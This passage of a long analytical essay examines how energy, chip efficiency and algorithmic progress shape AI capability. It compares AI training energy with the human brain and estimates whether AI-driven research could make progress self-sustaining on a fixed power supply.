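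Other changes may also bring larger gains at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Reinforcement learning may also work better at scale, since a small model rarely solves a problem and so has little to learn from, but nobody has measured this well.

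### Why energy and algorithms are hard to separate

Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, but this works neatly only if the two are independent. Suppose the developer in the running example raises its power from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt. With the exponents above, the Transformer's reducible loss falls by 19 per cent. An LSTM would need 24 times the compute for the same improvement. (The earlier estimate of a one-third fall came from Chinchilla's steeper curve, which used different text and split it into tokens differently.)

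The developer's effective compute has therefore risen tenfold in Transformer units and 24-fold in LSTM units. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline would conclude that algorithmic efficiency had more than doubled, although the developer had changed only its power supply.

Estimates of historical trends also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all trained in the same way. The models' algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming the constant twofold gain.

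If many past gains needed larger training runs, a shortage of power would slow algorithmic progress as well as scaling. It could also make new methods harder to find, because a method that would cut compute by a factor of 100 in a huge run may look no better than existing ones in a small test. Ho considers this argument suggestive but not conclusive. Capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than methods that help only at scale.

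### What 809 models show

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style test MMLU, to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer from those specific to each model.

Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.2. A model that scored 50 per cent at 100 megawatts would therefore score about 69 per cent at a gigawatt. Compute explained about a third of the variation across all the models. But it explained 77 per cent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88 per cent of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in the last.

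Efficiency still varied widely. Progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods, or about 3.4 times as efficient each year, measured between the periods' midpoints. Microsoft, the most efficient developer, got as much from each operation as small developers got from about 60. After allowing for developer, date and compute, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company can therefore train two models with the same energy and get very different results.

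Some of these differences don't reduce total energy use. Mertens and colleagues count help from a larger "teacher" model as part of a developer's advantage, but don't count the energy used to train the teacher. A model specialised in exam questions would also look efficient on this test. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics, the 90th and 10th percentiles differed by a factor of 186.

Compute can matter most at the frontier even while algorithms improve rapidly. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold in roughly two years, or about sevenfold a year. To reach higher scores, developers of the best models combined better methods with far more compute. In this sample, the compute they used grew about 5,000-fold, far more than any of the gains in efficiency.

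That figure overstates how much leading developers relied on compute. The sample's first leader was Llama 2 70B, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, was stronger. Compute for leading models grew 4- to 5-fold a year, or 16- to 25-fold in two years. Shared algorithmic progress of 3.4-fold a year would have contributed a factor of nearly 12 over two years, which is almost as much as compute contributed on a logarithmic scale.

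The regression may also attribute some gains from algorithms to compute. It applies the same efficiency gain to all models from the same period, whatever their size. If a new method helps large models more, the extra benefit looks like an effect of compute.

### Measuring capability per watt

These studies measure efficiency in computing operations, which leaves out the efficiency of the chips. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured models and chips together. They gave chat requests and reasoning questions, drawn from a set of about a million, to models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation, then divided the success rate by the chip's average power. A response counted as a success if it was correct or, for chat, if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a much larger model's.

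| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Success rate per kilowatt | 0.79 | 1.80 | 4.18 |
| Implied power | 293 watts | 271 watts | 171 watts |

The success rate per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models raised the success rate 3.1-fold, from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent, and chips that drew less power contributed a further factor of 1.7. Nvidia's data sheet for the oldest chip dates from 2019, so the hardware gain took longer than two years.

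A per-watt measure leaves out how long the chip takes to answer. A per-joule measure includes that time, so it better shows what a given amount of energy can achieve. Per joule, the gain was 18-fold. Models again contributed 3.1-fold, but chips contributed 5.9-fold because the newer ones also finished sooner.

Neither version is a general measure of intelligence. The success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so on these questions better success rates can raise the ratio by at most another factor of 1.4. Like tokens per joule, the ratio can also be high for weak models that use little power. A model that succeeds half as often on a tenth of the power would score five times as high.

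How an operator runs a model can affect its energy efficiency as much as several years of progress. Most of these tests handled one request at a time, but when a data-centre chip handled 64 together, its success rate per joule was 11 to 20 times as high. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day's traffic of 80 million requests, sending easy ones to small models and hard ones to a large model. A router that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time cut energy use by 64 per cent compared with sending everything to the large model, and a perfect router would have cut it by 80 per cent.

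### The energy spent finding better methods

Developers also use a lot of energy to find these savings. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6 per cent paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The share for final runs was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

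These shares measure spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations, because they use chips less efficiently: jobs fail and hardware sits idle between runs. Spending is a closer guide to energy, since a rented chip draws some power even when idle. If the OpenAI share held for energy, for every joule used in a final run, about nine would be used for other research and development.

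This makes it less surprising that followers can build models cheaply. A company that knows which methods worked elsewhere can skip many of the failed experiments, and one that trains on a stronger model's answers gets part of the benefit of that model's training. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, but it's unclear whether Z.ai's does.

The amount of algorithmic progress that extra energy can produce depends on how much of the work needs people. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, where experiments are the only input, ten times the experimental compute would eventually make OpenAI's algorithms about nine times as efficient. In their version that includes researchers and gives them about two thirds of the weight, the same increase would only double efficiency if the staff stayed the same.

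Suppose the developer in the running example gets ten times the power for both experiments and the final run. In the version with researchers, effective compute would eventually rise 20-fold and the time horizon would become 3.9 times as long, compared with 2.8 times with fixed algorithms and 7.7 times with experiments as the only input. All three increases in time horizon are smaller than the tenfold increase in power.

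### Capability per joule is not a constant

The energy needed for the final training run to reach a given capability has been falling quickly. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year and chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per joule each year, that energy falls by a factor of 4 to 14 a year, halving every three to six months. If algorithmic efficiency only doubles each year, the low end of Ho's range, the energy would still fall by a factor of 2.8 a year.

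With technology fixed, capability per joule falls as training runs grow. When ten times the energy gives 2.8 times the time horizon, the time horizon per joule falls by 72 per cent. A model's ratio of capability to energy therefore applies only to one method, chip and scale. Using it to predict the next model would ignore changes in all three.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the pace of improvement in algorithms is the largest source of uncertainty about whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff.

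## What the human brain shows

The human brain is the only other system known to do a wide range of intellectual work, and it uses far less energy than an AI data centre. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years, long enough to grow up and learn a profession, that comes to

**20 watts × 30 years = 1.9 × 10¹⁰ joules, or about 5 megawatt-hours**

The true total is probably a little higher. An adult's brain uses 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy, according to BioNumbers' *Fraction of daily energy budget allocated to brain*. But *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* reports that the share peaks in childhood at about 43 per cent. Even if the brain used twice as much power for the first ten years, the total would rise by only a third.

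Training Grok 4 took about 310 gigawatt-hours, or roughly 60,000 times as much. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying an estimated 246 million hours of H100 time by 700 watts per chip, then by 2.03 for other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three quarters because average power during training is below the peak. The number of hours is uncertain because it depends largely on vague public statements by xAI.

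### What the comparison leaves out

A child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, and the 5 megawatt-hours don't include the energy used to evolve it. Suppose that 10,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time over the past two million years, each with a 10-watt brain. Their brains would have used about 1,750 terawatt-hours, equal to 5,600 Grok 4 training runs. Most of that energy went into staying alive rather than testing new brain designs, so the total doesn't measure the energy needed to evolve the brain. But evolving it clearly took far more energy than a brain uses in one lifetime.

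The figure for Grok 4 is incomplete too, because it covers only the final training run. If that run took the same share of development spending as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, and energy use was proportional to spending, developing Grok 4 took about 3,200 gigawatt-hours in total. Grok 4 also learned from text that took people many lifetimes to write. People learn from text too, but no one can read nearly as much.

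However, xAI can train a model once and then run many copies, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Masley argues in *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* that training should be compared with manufacturing other products that hundreds of millions of people use. For a model with 300 million users, 310 gigawatt-hours is about one kilowatt-hour per user, which a brain uses in two days.

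Grok 4 and a person also have different skills. Grok 4 can answer questions on more subjects than any one person has studied, but it can't cook a meal or look after a child. The factor of 60,000 therefore compares the energy used in learning, not capability per joule.

### Energy per hour of work

The brain uses 20 watt-hours an hour, and the whole body about 100. The 0.6 watt-hours a free chatbot uses for a reply would power a brain for less than two minutes, so the brain of a person who took longer than that to write the same reply would use more energy than the chatbot. The larger agent request described earlier, at about 120 watt-hours, uses about as much energy as the brain does in six hours, or the whole body does in a little over an hour.

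Jacob Cannell has estimated the power needed to run an AI model the size of a brain. A single GPU can perform enough operations per second but has less than a thousandth of the memory required, so the model would have to be spread over about 1,000 GPUs. Together, the GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the model at once. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell put the total at a megawatt, or one kilowatt per copy. That is 100 times the 10 watts he attributes to a brain, but only about ten times the power of a whole body.

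Electricity is cheap enough that even a much larger gap might not matter to an employer. A system that used 1,000 times the power of a brain, or 20 kilowatts, would cost $1.60 to $4 an hour in electricity at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) pointed out that this is still below the local minimum wage. Energy would limit how many such systems could run, though. Cannell puts the world's power production at under 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million of them.

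### How many operations a brain needs

Grok 4 could have used more energy than a brain because its chips perform fewer operations per joule or because it needed more operations to learn. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of how much the brain computes, which nobody can measure directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

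Carlsmith's main method counts signals in the brain. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

A computer would also have to work out when each of about 10¹¹ nerve cells fires. A simple model that takes 13 operations per millisecond for each cell adds about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A more detailed model raises this to about 10¹⁷. But one group trained an artificial neural network to imitate a single nerve cell closely, and the network needed about ten million operations per millisecond. If every cell needed that much, the total would be about 10²¹ operations per second.

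Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He isn't a neuroscientist, and neuroscientists don't agree on how much of the brain's detail matters. The brain's energy use offers a rough check, because 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at body temperature. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed limits of this kind, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

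Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so his central estimate implies about 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime's learning. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second gives 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. According to the Epoch AI data in *Power & grid demand*, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| | Brain, 30 years | Grok 4, final run | Grok 4 compared with brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 5.3 megawatt-hours | 310,000 megawatt-hours | 59,000 times |
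| Operations, central estimate | 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 500 times |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10¹³ | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | About 1/110 |

On the central estimate, Grok 4 needed about 500 times as many operations as the brain and performed about 110 times fewer per joule. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the two systems perform about the same number of operations per joule, and nearly all of the energy gap comes from how they learn. At the high end, Grok 4 used only about five times as many operations, and most of the gap comes from hardware. We therefore can't use the brain to estimate precisely how much better learning algorithms could become.

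A trained model can use far fewer operations than a brain. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot reply takes about 10¹⁴ operations, which the brain performs in about a tenth of a second on Carlsmith's central estimate.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size. The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's reasons for putting the minimum energy of computation so far above the Landauer limit.

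Reliability accounts for a factor of about 50. Cannell says that erasing a bit with the minimum energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, would fail about half the time, and that erasing it reliably takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). But according to the reply, a machine can in principle recover nearly all of this energy when it erases the bit, and the bead experiment described earlier supports that. Frank, whose work both sides cite, commented on *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* that most analyses of such methods ignore the energy needed to control them. Cannell's figure is reasonable for conventional circuits, but it isn't a fundamental physical limit.

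The energy needed by synapses is harder to settle. Cannell treats a signal through a synapse as an analogue multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. He calculates that this takes about 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, random noise would swamp the result. The reply puts the energy in his estimate at about 6,000 electronvolts, while the Landauer limit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell answers that a real digital multiplier needs many more parts and wires than a synapse does.

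A critic in the prize discussion asked how the brain could be near any limit when each signal releases about 10,000 molecules and moves thousands of ions, all of which the cells then have to pump back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and adjusts its own strength, which takes precision. He cites measurements of about 5 bits in one brain region. At four times the energy for each extra bit, as mentioned earlier, a 5-bit synapse needs a sixty-fourth as much energy as an 8-bit one. He expects the most precise synapses to dominate the average energy use.

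Cannell's case is weakest on wiring. He models a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which loses energy when it copies the bit from its neighbour. This gives a minimum of about 10 to 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, close to what real chips use. But moving a bit doesn't require erasing it. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Byrnes (2023) adds in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that the voltage in a short wire rises almost everywhere at once, so there is no chain of separate copies.

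*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces another participant's counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable that could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second while losing 0.9 watts. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum.

Byrnes has a different explanation for why chips use so much more energy than the brain. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a signal along a wire. Because energy rises with the square of the voltage, sending signals at 500 millivolts uses about half a million times as much energy as necessary. Avoiding this would take billions of tiny voltage converters or a new kind of switch, and Byrnes doubts that either will reach commercial chips soon.

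The contest's judge initially supported Cannell's view and became much more sceptical of it, though he described himself as a layman. Cannell agreed that his limit applies only to conventional computers, not reversible ones.

The two sides were largely measuring the brain's distance from different limits. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs about a sixth as many operations per joule as the central estimate of the ceiling for CMOS chips at 16 bits, or a ninetieth if 4-bit operations are enough. That is broadly consistent with Cannell's narrower claim. The brain is also about 600,000 times below the Landauer limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, a gap close to Yudkowsky's figure. Either gap could be 100 times larger or smaller, given Carlsmith's range.

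### Chimpanzees, people and culture

Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and use a few times as much energy. Yet *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) points out that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. If size were the only difference between the brains, this would suggest that ability can rise much faster than energy use.

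The design of the brain changed as well. Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms explain most of the gap. He argues that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough, evolution would have produced us much sooner. The comparison is therefore like the historical trend in AI, where compute and algorithms improved together, and unlike the running example, where only power changes. Other animals also show that size isn't enough. According to *Brain Efficiency*, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion nerve cells in its neocortex, the brain's outer layer, compared with about 20 billion in humans.

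Comparing people is a better test of the effect of brain size alone, because human brains share nearly the same design. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence. Size therefore accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in intelligence, and some of that may reflect other causes, such as childhood nutrition. Size is only a rough guide to energy use, but people with similar brains clearly differ a great deal in what they can do. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* cited the mathematician John von Neumann as proof that a brain can be orders of magnitude more productive on about the same energy. Cannell rejected that conclusion, and supporting it would require a way to measure productivity.

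Yudkowsky, by contrast, uses the growth of human brains to argue that an AI improving its own algorithms might not run into steeply diminishing returns. A larger brain needs more food, so natural selection favours it only if the extra ability makes up for that need. He takes the continued growth as evidence that the benefit of additional brain tissue was rising, presumably because better wiring made it more useful. He also sees no sign that each successive improvement took evolution ten times as long as the last.

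The argument depends on reproductive success, which isn't the same as intelligence. Extra intelligence could have become more valuable because people had begun to use tools or live in larger groups, even if each gain was no easier to achieve. Yudkowsky himself says there is little solid data on how intelligence changes when a brain gains neurons but keeps the same algorithms.

Culture may also explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, without a comparable rise in the energy each brain used. People could do more because language let them build on what others had learned. Comparing a modern adult with a chimpanzee therefore credits one brain with the work of many generations. *New report*, Yudkowsky's announcement of his paper, lists among its questions how much of the credit belongs to smarter individuals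 and how much to a one-time change.

If a modest improvement in the brain made language and lasting culture possible, the jump in ability came from crossing a threshold, and another fourfold increase in brain size wouldn't necessarily bring a similar one. Culture can't explain the whole jump, though, since chimpanzees that grow up among people learn only a small part of what children learn.

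## Whether AI could speed up its own progress on a fixed power supply

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines. "There would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion," he wrote. In the modern version of the argument, a capable model helps find better algorithms, those algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and the new model does more AI research. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement.

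A developer needs power to run the AI researchers, run their experiments and train the next model. If the power supply and the chips stay the same, so does the total number of operations available for this work, and only algorithmic efficiency can rise.

The training energy needed for a given capability has been falling several-fold a year, so Good's intelligence explosion would not necessarily require new power stations, as it would if capability were simply proportional to energy. Whether progress could accelerate on fixed power depends on how strongly better models speed up the fall in training energy.

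Cunningham and colleagues point out that automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee an acceleration, because progress could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the last. They call progress "self-sustaining acceleration" if it keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or power, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

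### What can improve without more power

AI could improve software, design better chips, or work with robots to build more chips. Forethought treats each as a separate feedback loop. Running more chips requires more power. Better chips don't, but someone has to manufacture and install them, and current silicon technology leaves room for only about a 200-fold improvement. A developer can use better software on its existing chips straight away, so most of the debate is about software.

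Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It supposes that a future model takes 10²⁹ operations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for a person's lifetime of learning, a gap of five orders of magnitude. It then adds four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains out of living cells. The estimate for a lifetime of learning could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Software can probably still improve a lot, but nobody knows the limit.

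### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the software loop would have to be. They combine human staff, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort. In a common version of their model,

**yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1 − β) × research effort^λ**

As before, a positive β means that improvements get harder to find. A λ below one means that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. AI adds a link from efficiency back to research effort. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency increases research effort by m per cent, then

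**growth rate of efficiency ∝ efficiency^(λ × m − β)**

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ × m is greater than β, which is the same as saying that (λ ÷ β) × m is greater than one. The link m has two steps, because better algorithms raise capability and capability raises research effort. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore

**return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1**

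The return to research is λ ÷ β, and the other two factors are elasticities. If the product of the three is below one, progress with fixed inputs gradually slows.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have tripled each year, which gives a return of one. For the effect of efficiency on capability they use 6.5, the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the natural logarithm of compute. The remaining factor, e, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more ECI point. The condition becomes

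**1 × 6.5 × e > 1**

This holds if e is above about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured e directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

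The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions. It also covers only labour, and research needs computing too. On the other hand, 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and e appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The result also depends heavily on the return to research. Anson Ho's best guess, described earlier, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return is 2.1 instead of one. The table shows the product under both assumptions.

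| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples each year | Product if efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 times | 13% | 0.84 | 1.77 |

A twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The eightfold row matches the growth in lines of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more research. With tenfold growth in efficiency, even the fourfold gain would be enough for self-sustaining progress. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return again. It is therefore only a best guess that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, and better data could change that conclusion.

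### Why diminishing returns to compute don't settle the matter

Ten times the compute makes a model's time horizon only about three or four times as long, as earlier sections showed. Progress could still accelerate, because this affects only one of the three factors. With time horizon as the measure of capability, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.45 to 0.62 instead of 6.5. If the return to research is one, the condition for acceleration then holds when doubling the time horizon makes research at least 3 to 4.6 times as productive.

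The scale used to measure capability can't change whether AI could speed up its own progress. On a scale where compute raises capability more slowly, each percentage gain in capability adds more to research, so the two effects cancel. Diminishing returns would prevent an acceleration only if capability rose too slowly for the gain in research to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found signs that the time horizon responds less to compute in larger models, which would weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume the response stays constant, because the ECI has so far risen steadily with the logarithm of compute.

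### The case for an acceleration

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden, whose work Forethought published, begin their analysis when AI can do all AI research. If a new method then halves the operations each automated researcher needs, the same gigawatt can run twice as many of them. In the simplest version, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so m is one and whether progress speeds up depends only on the return to research.

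Tadepalli collects the published estimates of that return. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, based on progress in computer vision, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A study of chess programs found 0.83, and one of language models found 1.89. All these estimates come from periods when people did nearly all the research.

We can use these figures to see how much the threshold matters. In the table, we assume that AI researchers do all the research, never duplicate work, and need no additional compute for experiments. Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient.

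| Return to research | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 10 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 1.89 | 0.72 times | 1.7 years |

Progress accelerates if the return is above one and slows if it is below one, but crossing that threshold wouldn't necessarily make progress sudden. If the return is just above one, progress speeds up slowly at first, and if it is just below one, algorithms could still improve a thousandfold on the same power, but over a longer time.

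Tadepalli objects to treating efficiency as a simple increase in staff. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) from efficiency (the output per unit of compute on those tasks). Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed one.

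Greater efficiency gives a site with fixed power more AI labour, much as population growth gives a country more workers. But if only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people delay the rest. Rapid improvement in capability alone lets AI do more kinds of task, but the developer has to spread the same chips across them.

To estimate the return on efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of its yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. Tadepalli's estimate of the return on capability is 3.45. It is based on the growth of METR's time horizons, but counts only the 46 per cent of that growth that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute to better algorithms. It also assumes that AI research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, so that each doubling of the time horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the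 work that still needs people. This could be too optimistic, since much research is less self-contained than METR's tasks.

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of the draws, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an acceleration, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to span widely differing estimates.

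### The case that experiments need power

Tadepalli's model counts the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments. A developer can't tell whether a new training method works without training something, so a million AI researchers with no chips to experiment on might achieve very little. How much this omission matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might design each test more carefully, choose better ideas to try, or learn more from small models.

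Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well researchers can replace experimental compute. If it is above one, adding researchers can make up for a lack of experiments indefinitely, but if it is below one, the fixed amount of experimental compute limits how far research effort can grow. The table shows how research effort changes when a developer adds AI researchers but no experimental compute, assuming both start out equally important.

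| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying much more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes, but if they keep the ratio nearly the same, the two probably have to be used together.

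The first analysis, which compared research compute directly with staff, gave an elasticity of 2.58. But a larger model may also need larger experiments, because a method that works in a tiny model can fail in a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that counted how many experiments near the size of the leading model a company could afford. Each of those experiments had become more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The second analysis gave an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

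If the result showing that compute and research labor are good substitutes is right, a software-driven acceleration is possible, provided the return to research is high enough. If the elasticity is instead below one, an acceleration could happen only if improvements became easier to find as algorithms advanced, so that even a fixed human staff would make ever faster progress. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

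The data don't show which analysis is right. Both analyses use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption seriously weakens the second analysis, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. They also estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

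If a useful experiment takes a thousandth of the compute of a full 100-day training run, the whole gigawatt site can complete one every 2.4 hours. Using half the site to run AI researchers would double the time between experiments to 4.8 hours. Better algorithms would let that half run more researchers, but they wouldn't increase the number of experiments the site could run at a thousandth of full scale. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth of that size, the site could run ten times as many on the same power.

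### When better algorithms stop helping

The condition also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as additional compute does. If some methods save more in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, that may not hold on fixed power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

**capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute) × training compute**

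Here better algorithms raise capability only until efficiency equals training compute, measured in suitable units. After that, more efficiency adds nothing to capability, so the feedback condition fails no matter how much AI helps with research. Capability stays at the square of training compute until the developer gets more chips or power. Ten times the training compute would raise this ceiling a hundredfold.

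Less extreme versions would also make the condition harder to meet. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold in small models. If research effort triples each year, the required gain per ECI point rises from 15 to 18 per cent at the first rate and to 42 per cent at the second.

However, developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve results at a fixed size, and AI systems doing research could look for them too. University laboratories already do some of this work because they can't afford large runs. Past progress therefore doesn't show how quickly algorithms would improve under a fixed power supply.

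AI might also accelerate only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the easy gains run out. They think AI will help most where a program can easily check the result, such as making existing code run faster on chips, and less in designing new architectures. METR's expenditure-horizon study, in which agents soon ran out of useful small changes, fits this pattern.

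An acceleration could also be narrow, because the feedback loop depends only on the skills that help with AI research. AI might improve quickly at coding, mathematics and refining algorithms, but slowly at work that is harder to check.

### Evidence from 2026

Developers now use AI throughout their research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug training systems and run experiments, and that each researcher's token output more than doubled with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about direction in the work Claude handles between major advances.

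OpenAI also announced in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. In their model, if a developer divides its budget well, the proportion it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. They estimate that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of a model. For e to reach 0.15, inference would have to take up between half and nearly all of research spending. OpenAI hasn't published its share, and a rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent would fit its announcement.

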